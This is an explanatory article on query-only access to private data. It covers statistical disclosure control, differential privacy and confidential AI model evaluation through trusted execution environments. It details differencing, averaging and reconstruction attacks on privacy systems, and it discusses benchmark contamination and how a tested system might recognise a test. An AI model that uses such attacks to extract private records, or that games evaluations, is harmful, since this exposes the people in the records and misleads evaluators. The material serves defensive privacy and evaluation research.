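# Query-only access to private data through trusted execution environments, and whether AI models can be audited this way

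## What is a query-only data system, and why would anyone test an AI model through one?

A query-only data system lets outsiders run computations on private records without reading them. The outsider writes a program, and the organization that keeps the records (the data holder) runs it where the records are stored and releases only the results it approves. Hospitals and statistical agencies work this way. More recently, a few AI developers and outside testers have tried a similar arrangement on AI models, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read.

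A German study of medication risks is a good example of a query-only system without special hardware. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts studied hospital patients who take several drugs at once, without direct access to their records, which were held in separate systems at separate university hospitals. The analysts wrote scripts in the statistics language R and put them in a shared code repository. Staff at each hospital ran the scripts on the local records to produce counts, medians and regression estimates. The staff then checked these figures for data protection problems and uploaded what passed, and the analysts pooled the figures centrally. Ten centres contributed data on nearly 800,000 hospital encounters from about 500,000 patients.

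The hospitals kept the record-level data, which has one row per patient, stay or prescription, and shared aggregate results, which are numbers computed over many records. An aggregate can still describe a single person, as when a table cell counts one patient with a rare disease. This is why *Research protocol for an observational health data analysis*, the plan for a prostate cancer study across several sites, encourages each site to keep its minimum cell count above 5.

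Query-only access can make it easier for data holders to approve a study. *International Comparisons of Harmonized Laboratory Value Trajectories to Predict Severe COVID-19* covered 342 hospitals in six countries, and each site ran the queries itself and uploaded six tables of counts and statistics. The researchers report that sites got institutional approval faster because patient-level files never moved. The drawback is that analysts cannot inspect the patient records themselves. In the German project, hospital staff often entered events after the fact, so the analysts could not tell from a time stamp whether a drug came before the harm. When a hospital's figures looked wrong, they could only ask its staff to run the script again.

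Outside researchers have already used this workflow to study an AI system. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot at the French video platform Dailymotion, which used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data on how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. It gave the researchers mock data, invented rows in the same format, so that they could write their code. They submitted a question and a program, and Dailymotion reviewed both before letting the program run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos. But they could study only what the company had already logged. They could not run the algorithm on their own inputs, which most tests of a language model require.

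### The dilemma in testing a model

A language model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, which are adjusted during training. Anyone who has both can run the model anywhere without the knowledge of the company that owns it (the developer). To find out what the model can do, an outside party (the auditor, or evaluator when it brings its own tests) runs it on a test set, which is a set of questions with known answers or a scoring rule. These questions should not appear in the data the developer used to train or tune the model. If they do, which is called contamination, a good score may reflect recall.

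Most developers of the strongest models keep the weights to themselves and offer an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in a prompt over the internet and sends back the model's answer. If an evaluator sends a secret test through the API, the developer receives every question in plain text. Contracts and promises not to log the prompts help, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to keep them. If the evaluator instead gets a copy of the weights and runs the test on its own computers, the developer has to trust the evaluator's security, because a stolen copy cannot be taken back. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark (a standard test set). Most of these researchers work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software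 they propose as the remedy, so they have a stake in the problem, though their description of it is hard to dispute. The problem does not arise with open-weight models, because the evaluator can download them.

Some test makers already act on this worry. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, evaluated OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept their fully private set away from the API (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

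### What contamination does to scores

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers leak a test into the training data on purpose. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). They mixed the 5,000 problems of MATH, a competition mathematics test, and their solutions into the training text. The number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162, while the total amount of text stayed the same for each model size. Up to about 10 copies, scores hardly differed from those of models trained without the test. At about 100 copies, they jumped. But the models had not learned any mathematics. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero,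 the same level as the models that had never seen the test.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the test probably made up a much larger share of their training text than any one test would in a web crawl. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of all the text the largest model saw and a fifth of what the smallest saw. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text weakens the effect. Even a single copy lowered the models' prediction error on the test text below the minimum that their fitted curve gives for unlimited training on clean text. However, that minimum is an extrapolation, and one copy barely changed the models' test scores.

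A leak late in training inflates scores more, because the test questions are concentrated in less data. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed 7-billion-parameter models that earlier researchers had deliberately tuned on test questions. They measured how much more accurate each model was on the original wording than on a paraphrase, then subtracted the same gap for the base model before tuning. By this measure, the leaked tests inflated accuracy by about 19 percentage points, or about 6 when the model went through them only once. Models tuned on the legitimate training questions showed no gain.

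The same study also gives the best reason not to be alarmed. Across 47 public models, a ranking by original questions and a ranking by paraphrases agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. If a test has leaked into every model's training to a similar degree, the scores are all too high but the ranking is still right. However, these models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and newer ones seem to vary more in how much they have absorbed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four recent base models (models before their final tuning) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model went on to write out another complete item, with the answer, that was not in its input.

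Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming test HumanEval this way, and 85% of the science test OpenBookQA. Marking every leaked item wrong lowers its average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moves it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points. ERNIE's corrected score doesn't estimate its ability, because it might have solved some of the leaked items without relying on the leak, and the probe misses any leak the model doesn't recite. Still, Xiao and Cheng would expect rankings to fail when the gap between models is this large.

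This problem is not new, but developers now drop tests because of it. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues suspected about half of 31 open models of having trained on benchmark data, mostly on the questions meant for training, with signs of leaked test questions in some. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used one model to question three others, its own GPT-5.2 and one each from Anthropic and Google, about a well-known set of software repair tasks. All three could reproduce the reference fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and called for more privately authored tests.

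These studies show that a leaked test can stop measuring what it should, but nearly all the tests they examined were public, and none of the papers traces a leak to prompts that an evaluator sent through an API. Nor do they estimate how often private tests leak through the developer's own service. An outsider could hardly measure that, because the developer holds both the logs and the training data. The case for hiding the questions rests more on this inability to check than on any known incident.

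### Privacy for both sides

Bucknall and colleagues define this dilemma formally. A developer M and an evaluator E each have a private set (P_M and P_E) of things they know and want to keep from the other. Each also has a required set (R_M and R_E) of things they need from the other for the evaluation to go ahead. There is a privacy problem if one needs something the other wants to hide, so that P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M. If both overlaps occur, the two have a mutual privacy problem.

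AI developers guard their models' weights, architecture, training data and safety measures. Evaluators want to know which version of a model they are testing. They often also want a version without safeguards, access to the model's internals, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities make a test statistically more efficient, but they also let a determined user work out part of the model's architecture.

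The second overlap concerns what the evaluator wants to hide from the developer. An evaluator hides its questions to prevent contamination, or because they touch on subjects such as cyberattacks and would be dangerous if they leaked. It may want to hide its methods too. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such cues, since it usually knows when a test is taking place. The developer, in turn, needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling access securely. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which exposes the questions even though the developer doesn't really need to see them. A method that gave the same assurance without watching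 would therefore remove the conflict.

They conclude that an evaluation without privacy on both sides is hard to trust, and that current practice mainly protects the developer. Evaluations are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that evaluations should be open so that the public can judge their quality. They answer that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that the level of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the subject is. That seems right for dangerous knowledge, though the public would then have to trust the accreditor. The second objection is that developers can help evaluators if they can see the methods. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would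 rather give evaluators deeper access and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows. This is a real drawback, and they do not estimate how large it is.

### Three arrangements

Query-only access can answer to quite different needs, depending on who has something to hide.

| Arrangement | Who holds secrets | Whose program is distrusted | Who reads the output |
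|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical system | The data holder (records) | The analyst's | The analyst, after the data holder's check |
| Confidential test | The evaluator (questions) and the developer (weights) | The developer's: the model and the code that runs it | The evaluator; the developer gets a score at most |
| Audit on a third party's records | The data holder (records) and the developer (weights) | The developer's and the auditor's | The auditor, in aggregate only |

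A statistical system must hide its records from an outside analyst. Because the analyst reads the output, the output has to be coarse. In a confidential test of an AI model, the outsider is the evaluator, who owns the secret test questions, and the system must hide them from the model's developer. The evaluator wrote the questions, so it can read every answer in full without learning anything private about them. The system instead has to limit what it returns to the developer.

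Testing an AI model confidentially also changes which program is under suspicion. A hospital can read an analyst's R script line by line before it runs. In a confidential test, the model is itself a program running on secret data, and the developer does not want anyone to read it. Trask and colleagues note that black-box code inside a protected environment might copy a user's data out, so something has to limit what the code can do, in addition to hiding the memory from the machine's operator. The test also can't run on either side's own computer, because the developer could see the questions or the evaluator could see the weights. It could run in a TEE instead, which can give both sides a signed report on the software it is running before either hands anything over.

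An audit that uses a third party's records has both difficulties. MedPerf, a platform from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests medical AI models on patient data that never leaves the institution holding it. A hospital in that position has to protect its records from two outside programs, the model and the code that scores it. If the records must stay hidden from both the developer and the auditor, neither can examine the cases the model got wrong.

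## How do statistical and health data systems run an outsider's program?

In the German medication study, hospital staff ran each of the analysts' scripts themselves. Services with many users need a more standardized process. LISSY, which serves researchers who study income and wealth, accepts almost any statistical script and screens it automatically. DataSHIELD, used mostly for health data, accepts only calls to functions its developers wrote in advance. OpenSAFELY, which works on English patient records, lets researchers write their own code and has people check the results.

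### LISSY

The Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) collects household surveys and recodes them so that researchers can compare countries. Its databases cover nearly 1,000 studies from more than 50 countries, according to ADR UK's *Luxembourg Income Study joins the SafePod Network* (2025). Most of those countries restrict access to the records, so researchers cannot download them. Instead, they send programs to LISSY, the LIS remote-execution system.

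Suppose a researcher wants to know how wages varied with education in Luxembourg in 2010. She first registers with LIS, which allows scholarly and educational use, forbids commercial use, and requires users to renew their access every year. She then writes a script in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata. Where the script would normally open a data file, she writes "lu10p", the code for the file on individuals. She can debug the script at home on small artificial sample files, but she cannot draw conclusions from them.

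LISSY checks the script before it runs and the output afterwards, mainly for anything that could display individual records. LIS's forbidden commands include "print" in SAS and SPSS; "list" in Stata, which shows rows of data; and commands that browse or delete files. A frequency table of a continuous variable such as income also raises an alert, because many of its values belong to a single household. LISSY moves suspicious jobs to a secure area, where a staff member reviews them by hand. Very long output can also be held there.

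If nothing raises an alert, the researcher gets her results as text, usually within minutes. LIS's *Job Submission* guide warns that anyone who tries to view individual records may lose access. LIS needs this warning because blocking commands such as "print" and "list" doesn't prevent every disclosure. For example, a script can still compute the average income of a group that contains only one household, which is that household's income.

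*Confidentiality and linked data* (2019), a review of the risks in such systems, found no confidentiality breaches in over 10,000 LISSY requests. That is reassuring, although some breaches may have gone unnoticed. LIS (2025) rebuilt parts of the system in November 2025 to handle higher job volumes, but its announcement doesn't give current job totals.

### DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD is a set of R packages for analysing records at several institutions without moving them. Each institution installs the server functions next to its data. According to the manual (DataSHIELD, 2026), these functions share only summary statistics and check their output against thresholds that the institution sets.

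An analyst who wants to count patients by smoking status and diagnosis at three hospitals can type one command, "ds.table", in an R session on her own computer. A matching function at each hospital builds the table from the local records and, by default, refuses to return it if any cell has a count of 1 or 2. In test code from DataSHIELD (2025), the second of three studies fails with a message that at least one non-zero count is below 3, while the other two report no errors. No person has to approve the result. The analyst can infer from a refusal that a small group exists, but not its exact count.

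An analyst can keep working with a table of counts she isn't allowed to see. According to DataSHIELD's *ds.table* documentation, she gets a table of position numbers instead. A 13 in a cell means that the true count is the thirteenth number in a list on the hospital's server, where her later commands can use it.

This design is much more restrictive than LISSY's, because an analyst who needs a method that isn't in the library has to wait for someone to write it. It also leaves many decisions to each institution. DataSHIELD's documentation allows a minimum count of 1, which is no limit, because a study of a rare disease may otherwise be impossible. Institutions run their own installations, so there is no central log of DataSHIELD's total use.

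### OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to analyse the records of general practitioners (GPs) in England. A researcher writes code on randomly generated dummy data, then submits it to run on the real records. Anyone can see all the code and a log of every job, which includes the name of the person who started it. On 12 June 2026, the log showed a failed request from a University of Manchester project on identifying pregnancies, and a successful one from the same project less than three hours later.

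The researcher first sees her results inside the secure environment, through a tool called Airlock. She has no access to patient records, but she can read tables that nobody else has checked. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes the next steps. She looks for disclosure risks herself, then fills in a form that explains each file and what she has done to protect it. Two trained output checkers, who can't see the patient records either, examine the files and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The files leave the environment only when both checkers have approved them.

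Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests come back in under seven days. A project may need only a few requests. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) found a median of two per project across 84 projects, though many were still running.

Researchers must follow a policy on permitted methods, but the strictest limits are on the results they can release. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025) forbids results that could identify a patient, a doctor, a single GP practice, or a local authority or smaller area. This rules out a league table of named practices, even one that reveals nothing about any patient. Researchers who repeatedly ask for forbidden results may be suspended.

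By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the system on more than 200 projects, with over 100 published outputs (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The log had reached request number 26,291 by 12 June, but the numbering includes failed requests and the institute's internal work. Until February 2026, researchers could apply only for COVID-19 studies. Over 80% of GP practices had agreed to wider use, according to the minutes of a January meeting (OpenSAFELY, 2026). NHS England decides on applications and now charges project teams £25,000, according to the call for applications (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The wider service is still a pilot, due to end on 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*.

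### Writing code for unseen data

All of these systems have to help people write programs for records they can't see, and they usually do it with mock data. Portugal's central bank, for instance, sends outside researchers random data that keeps the variable descriptions, the links between files and the time structure of the original. *How to Work with Pseudo-Data* (2024), a guide from the bank's research laboratory, BPLIM, says the data's only purpose is to help researchers prepare scripts. Researchers can use mock data to check that a script reads the right columns and runs to the end, but they won't discover an impossible date of birth in the real records, or a hospital's change of units halfway through, unless whoever made the mock data already knew about it.

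Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) lets researchers view some real output that staff haven't reviewed, so that they can improve their scripts. The "internal use" mode of its job submission system, which provides this access, blocks some commands, and researchers may not copy, print or photograph what they see. Submitting such results as if they were approved is a breach of contract, according to IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)*. This access makes debugging easier, but the protection then depends on researchers following the rules they agreed to.

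### Small counts, rounding and regressions

The most common output rule is a minimum cell count. OpenSAFELY removes any count of 7 or fewer and rounds the rest to the nearest 5. This example comes from OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*:

| Age | Heart disease, true count | Heart disease, released | Population, true count | Population, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 3 | Removed | 18 | 20 |
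| 31–40 | 8 | 10 | 23 | 25 |
| 41–50 | 16 | 15 | 31 | 30 |
| 51+ | 23 | 25 | 44 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 116 | 120 |

The released totals are sums of the released figures. If the researcher removed the 3 but left the other counts and the total exact, a reader could recover it by subtracting those counts from the total.

Rounding protects against subtraction between tables. Suppose one table counts 28 patients with heart disease in some age group, and another counts 27 men with heart disease in the same group. Neither number is small, but subtracting them reveals that exactly one patient is not a man. After rounding to the nearest 5, the tables show 30 and 25, and the true difference could be from 1 to 9. The same problem arises when a researcher reruns a study after a small change, such as adding one diagnosis code, and compares the new count with the old.

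OpenSAFELY rounds counts to the nearest 5. It used to remove only counts up to 5, so a published 5 could only mean 6 or 7. It now removes counts up to 7, so the smallest published number is 10, which can mean anything from 8 to 12.

There is no agreed minimum, however. DataSHIELD's default is 3. HBS (2026), the Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland, requires at least 10 and allows up to 20 working days to clear final outputs. DataSHIELD's developers write in the *ds.listDisclosureSettings* documentation that "in practice it is very easy to get around any block", and doubt whether a threshold's benefits justify the harm to science. Their objection is reasonable for a determined attacker, but a threshold still prevents accidents, which are probably the more common problem when the users are registered researchers.

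Regressions need different rules, because they return coefficients rather than counts. Imagine a model that predicts blood pressure from age, with one extra yes/no variable that is "yes" for a single patient. Ordinary least squares fits that patient perfectly, since the extra coefficient affects nobody else:

blood pressure = a + b × age + c

If the published coefficients are a = 80, b = 0.8 and c = 25, and the patient is known to be 50, her blood pressure was 80 + 40 + 25 = 145.

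DataSHIELD limits the number of parameters in a regression to a share of the sample size, by default 0.33, so a model fitted to 1,000 people can have at most 330 parameters. This stops an analyst from giving every patient their own variable. But the model above has only three parameters, so the cap alone wouldn't block it. A system also needs a minimum size for each group that a variable identifies. OpenSAFELY's guidance treats coefficients as generally safe if they come from "genuine analyses", so its checkers have to notice when an analysis isn't genuine.

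### Which systems add noise?

Many of these systems don't add random noise to their answers, and so don't offer differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the odds of each possible answer. LISSY relies on screening, staff review and the threat of losing access. A DataSHIELD table that passes the threshold contains the real counts. OpenSAFELY's rounding distorts the numbers, and the Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023) groups rounding with methods that introduce error. But the rounding follows a fixed rule, not a random one, and comes with no bound on what many answers together could reveal. The institute instead asks checkers to judge each output in its context.

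The Australian Bureau of Statistics does add noise. Its TableBuilder website slightly alters the counts in tables that people make from census and survey records. The Survey Statistician's *Country Reports* (2026) describes the method. Every record has a permanent random key, and the software combines the keys of the people in a cell to choose the noise. The same group of people gets the same noise each time, so an analyst can't average it away by repeating the question.

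The bureau now wants to add noise to results from its DataLab, a data enclave (a controlled environment in which approved researchers work on confidential records), partly to save labour. DataLab sessions rose from about 13,000 a year to more than 38,000 in 2023, and staff still check most of the output by hand. They also have to consider whether outputs that are harmless alone could reveal confidential information when combined. Prototype tools let researchers add the noise before they submit their results, and let staff verify automatically that the researchers used an approved method. By July 2026, the tools had been through initial user tests, and a wider rollout was planned.

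### A validation server for US tax data

The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and its partners have been building a more ambitious system, a "validation server" for US tax records. *Communicating Quality While Building a Privacy-Preserving Validation Server* (Tyagi, 2024) describes the current arrangement, in which most people can get only published summary tables and a few researchers get full access. The server would offer a level of access between these two.

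In the system Burman (2024) describes, a researcher develops a program on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones. She submits the program, and the server runs it on the confidential records and adds random noise that averages zero to the results. Results that are more sensitive to outliers get more noise, such as an average that one very rich taxpayer could move a long way. Each researcher also has a privacy budget that limits how many estimates she can obtain, so unlike a LISSY user, she has to decide which results she needs most.

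Keeping the answers useful is difficult. Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses*, tested existing methods on tax and survey data. The methods worked for simple statistics about one variable but did poorly at producing accurate regression estimates and confidence intervals. This is a serious limitation, since regressions are much of what economists would want from tax records. The later prototype uses an approach based on work by the economists Raj Chetty and John Friedman, which Burman calls a more flexible relaxation of differential privacy. It can compute counts, means, variances and common regressions, but with a weaker privacy guarantee.

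According to McDonald (2024), the team finished its first automated prototype in 2021 and a second, working one in early 2024, and planned to spend the rest of that year on user testing and publicity. The system is therefore still a prototype, while researchers already depend on LISSY and OpenSAFELY. Bowen, Snoke and colleagues describe the same gap across the field in *The Case for Researching Applied Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, with practical applications far behind the theory.

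### Whom these systems trust

Everyone has to trust the host. LIS can read both the household records and the researcher's script. OpenSAFELY also publishes the script. Publishing it suits academic research, where other people should be able to check the code, but not a developer that keeps its model secret. The researcher also has to trust the host to run her program unaltered on the right data. She usually has little reason to doubt this, because a statistical archive gains nothing by faking a regression.

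The host also knows who the analyst is and can punish her for misuse, which deters many of the attacks that noise would otherwise have to prevent. *Confidentiality and linked data* points out that remote job systems store every request, which makes deliberate misuse straightforward to prove. It also reports that some registered users mounted coordinated attacks on an Australian remote access system, though they were trying to get more control over the data and not to identify anyone. The threat of suspension is a stronger deterrent to a researcher whose career depends on access than to someone who needs to steal a secret only once.

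One body can usually approve or refuse a project. NHS England decides which projects may use OpenSAFELY, and each DataSHIELD institution sets the rules for its own records. *The Secure Query System*, by Snoke, describes a partial exception, another US tax project that links a client's data to federal earnings records and returns aggregate statistics.

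## Why must the answers be noised, and how much noise is enough?

Subtracting one harmless count from another can expose a single patient, as in the heart disease example above. In a differencing attack, the attacker chooses questions to make this happen. Suppose a journalist knows that only one of the 1,000 patients in a hospital database, a politician, has a birthday on 4 May. She asks how many patients have a diagnosis of depression, and the system returns 213. She then asks the same question about patients whose birthday is not 4 May and gets 212, so she learns that the politician has a diagnosis of depression.

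Rounding makes the attack less reliable without stopping it. If the system rounds to the nearest 5, 213 becomes 215 and 212 becomes 210, so the journalist still learns the diagnosis. If the true counts were 212 and 211, she would see 210 twice and learn nothing. The rounded counts expose a diagnosis in about one case in five. She can improve her odds by leaving the same few other patients out of both questions, and varying which patients she leaves out until the two counts fall on different sides of a rounding boundary.

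Random noise works better, because the journalist can't tell whether a difference of 1 comes from the noise or from the politician. How much noise the system needs depends on how many questions it answers.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a system with too little noise gives away nearly its whole database. Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, summarise the result. A database covers n people, and each person i has a secret value x_i, which is 1 (say, for a diagnosis of depression) or 0. A query selects a subset q of these people, and the system returns their total plus an error:

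a_q = (sum of x_i over everyone in q) + e_q

If the errors grow more slowly than √n, an attacker can recover all but a small fraction of the secret values by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers handle quickly.

A simplified case shows why this is possible. The attacker can ask about every subset, and no answer is off by more than E. She searches for any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within E. Some number of people, k, have a true value of 1 but a 0 in her list. Their true total is k, and their total in her list is 0. The system's answer about this group is within E of both totals, so k is at most 2E. The same argument applies to people whose true value is 0 but who have a 1 in her list, so her list is wrong about at most 4E people. If the noise never exceeds 5, she makes at most 20 mistakes, whether the database covers a thousand people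 or a million.

An attacker can't ask about every subset, since even a group of 100 people has more than 10^30 subsets. But Dinur and Nissim showed that a manageable number of random subsets is enough when the noise stays well below √n. If the attacker's list is wrong about a fixed share of the people, its total for a random subset will usually differ from the true total by roughly √n, and noise well below that can't hide the difference.

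### The averaging attack on TableBuilder

TableBuilder, the Australian census tool, adds noise within a small range. To defend against averaging, it always gives the same group of people the same noise. Asghar and Kaafar (2019) got around this defence in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* by asking different sets of questions whose true answers add up to the same number.

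To find the population of a suburb, for example, an attacker can ask how many residents are under 20 and how many are 20 or over, then add the two counts. She can then split the residents at 30 instead, or put teenagers and people in their forties in one group and everyone else in the other. The true total is the same for every split, but each new group's count has its own noise. With eleven age groups, she can split the residents into two groups in 1,023 ways.

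If the noise is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the sum of two noisy counts has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging 200 such sums reduces this to 0.14, and rounding the average to the nearest whole number almost always gives the exact total. The attacker can also find the size of a group too small for the tool to show, by working out the exact totals with and without that group and subtracting one from the other.

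Asghar and Kaafar attacked synthetic records instead of the real census, for ethical reasons. The records sat behind an interface to the same algorithm, which added noise of up to 2 and suppressed counts up to 4. With 400 queries per count, they recovered all 107 of the counts they wanted and told six suppressed counts apart from 56 true zeros. With 100 queries per count, they still got 104 right. More noise slowed the attack. On an extract from the US census with noise of up to 5, they needed 500 queries per count to recover 93% of the counts.

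The Australian Bureau of Statistics acknowledged the problem and told Asghar and Kaafar that it would cap each user's queries, monitor the logs and show unregistered guests only highly aggregated data. These measures probably deter casual attackers, but Asghar and Kaafar doubt that they are enough. A cap low enough to stop the attack would also stop a lot of legitimate work, and a careful attacker can scatter her queries among innocent ones. The two researchers argue that the noise has to grow with the number of queries. Averaging t answers divides the noise by √t, so the noise in each answer must be at least on the order of √t to keep the average uncertain.

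### The reconstruction attack on Diffix

Cohen and Nissim carried out a version of the 2003 attack on Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak that sits between an analyst and a database. Diffix allowed unlimited counting queries. It added noise to each count, with more noise for every extra condition in the query, and it suppressed small counts and blocked many operations. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks and gave researchers access to test databases.

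The attack requires random subsets of clients, but listing the members of each subset would take many conditions, and Diffix would have added a lot of noise to such a query. Cohen and Nissim used the clients' ID numbers to generate the subsets. A typical query multiplied each ID number by a prime, raised the product to a power such as 0.7, and selected clients by a single digit of the result. These queries were short, and the subsets they selected were random enough for the attack.

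Cohen and Nissim tried to find out which of 73 loans from a Czech bank had a particular status. They sent 3,500 queries and received answers with noise of standard deviation 4. A linear program then found the values that disagreed least with these answers, and all 73 were correct. The attack also got every loan right in three larger groups, of up to 142 loans. It required a list of the client numbers, but in a simulation they recovered most of that list too, identifying 11 of the 12 client numbers in use in a range of about 100, with no false positives.

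Aircloak reported that it had fixed the problem. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, explains that an attacker can no longer specify which people an answer includes. The attack would now need a text column that identifies people and contains many random characters, such as a randomly assigned ID. Restricting queries this way may well work for a tool that only returns counts, but it is much harder in a system that runs outsiders' programs, because a program can select people in any way its author likes.

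### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, sets a limit that holds for any attack. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely. For ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, and for ε = 1 it is about 2.7. Suppose the journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that the politician has depression. After one answer with ε = 1, she can't reasonably be more than 73% sure, even if she already knows every other patient's record.

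The simplest way to meet this definition for a count is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so its sensitivity (the most that one record can change the answer) is 1. The system adds random noise z from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|)

This density is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. The density of an output y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 213|) if the true count is 213, and to e^(−ε|y − 212|) if it is 212. The distances from y to 213 and to 212 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. *Privacy Integrated Queries* (McSherry, 2010) gives a short version of this proof.

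The noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, and only about 5% of answers will be off by more than 3. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the database, so it is trivial for a count of a million but serious for a count of four.

For other statistics, the noise scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. This stops an attacker from magnifying someone's secret until it stands out from the noise. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan's *Differential Privacy Under Fire* gives the example of a query that returns 1,000 if John Doe is over 40, and 0 otherwise. Its sensitivity is 1,000, so the system must add 1,000 times as much noise as it would to a count.

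### Spending a privacy budget

When a system gives several answers, their epsilons add up. If it gives one answer with ε₁ and another with ε₂, the bounds on the probabilities multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). This holds even if the analyst chooses her second question after seeing the first answer. The data holder can therefore set a total privacy budget in advance and subtract each answer's epsilon from it. The epsilons don't add up when the answers cover groups that don't overlap. If an analyst asks for one count per region, each person affects only one of the counts, so the whole set uses no more of the budget than the count with the largest epsilon.

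Now suppose the journalist has found out that exactly 212 of the other patients have depression. She only needs to know whether the total is 212 or 213. This table shows what she gets if the hospital answers once, and if it answers the same question 200 times with fresh noise:

| | Epsilon per answer | Total epsilon | Standard deviation of one answer | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
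| One answer | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 200 answers without a shared budget | 1 | 200 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 200 answers that share a budget of 1 | 0.005 | 1 | 283 | 20 |

A single answer leaves her in doubt. If the hospital answers 200 times at ε = 1 each, her average is off by only about 0.1, and she knows the diagnosis. If the 200 answers must share a total budget of ε = 1, each has a noise scale of 200. Even their average is then far too noisy to tell 212 from 213, and is less accurate than one answer using the whole budget.

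An honest analyst who asks 200 different questions gets equally noisy answers. Noise with a standard deviation of 283 makes a count of 213 useless, though it would hardly matter in a national count of several million. A system can at least avoid using up its privacy budget on repeated questions by returning the same noisy answer each time.

The data holder can also reduce the noise by accepting a slightly weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. Asghar and Kaafar note that the noise then needs to grow only with the square root of the number of queries, so four times as many queries require about twice the noise instead of four times as much.

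None of this determines which epsilon the data holder should choose. Roy, Setty and colleagues write in *Airavat* that no general recommendation is possible, because the right value depends on the data, the purpose and the threat. Haeberlen and colleagues attach the budget to the database and not to each analyst, because analysts could otherwise pool their answers. Once the budget is used up, the system can never answer another question about those records. This is a serious limitation for a hospital or a statistical agency, and may help explain why so many still rely on registered users and human checkers.

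### Programs with unknown sensitivity

The sensitivity of a count is obvious, but an outsider's program could compute anything. Roy and colleagues imagine an online shop that lets an outsider analyse its orders. The program is supposed to count the orders on a particular day, but it returns a million if a certain customer is in the data and zero if not. Noise suited to an ordinary order count wouldn't hide that difference. Working out the sensitivity of arbitrary code is generally difficult, so researchers have built systems that limit each record's influence whatever the code does.

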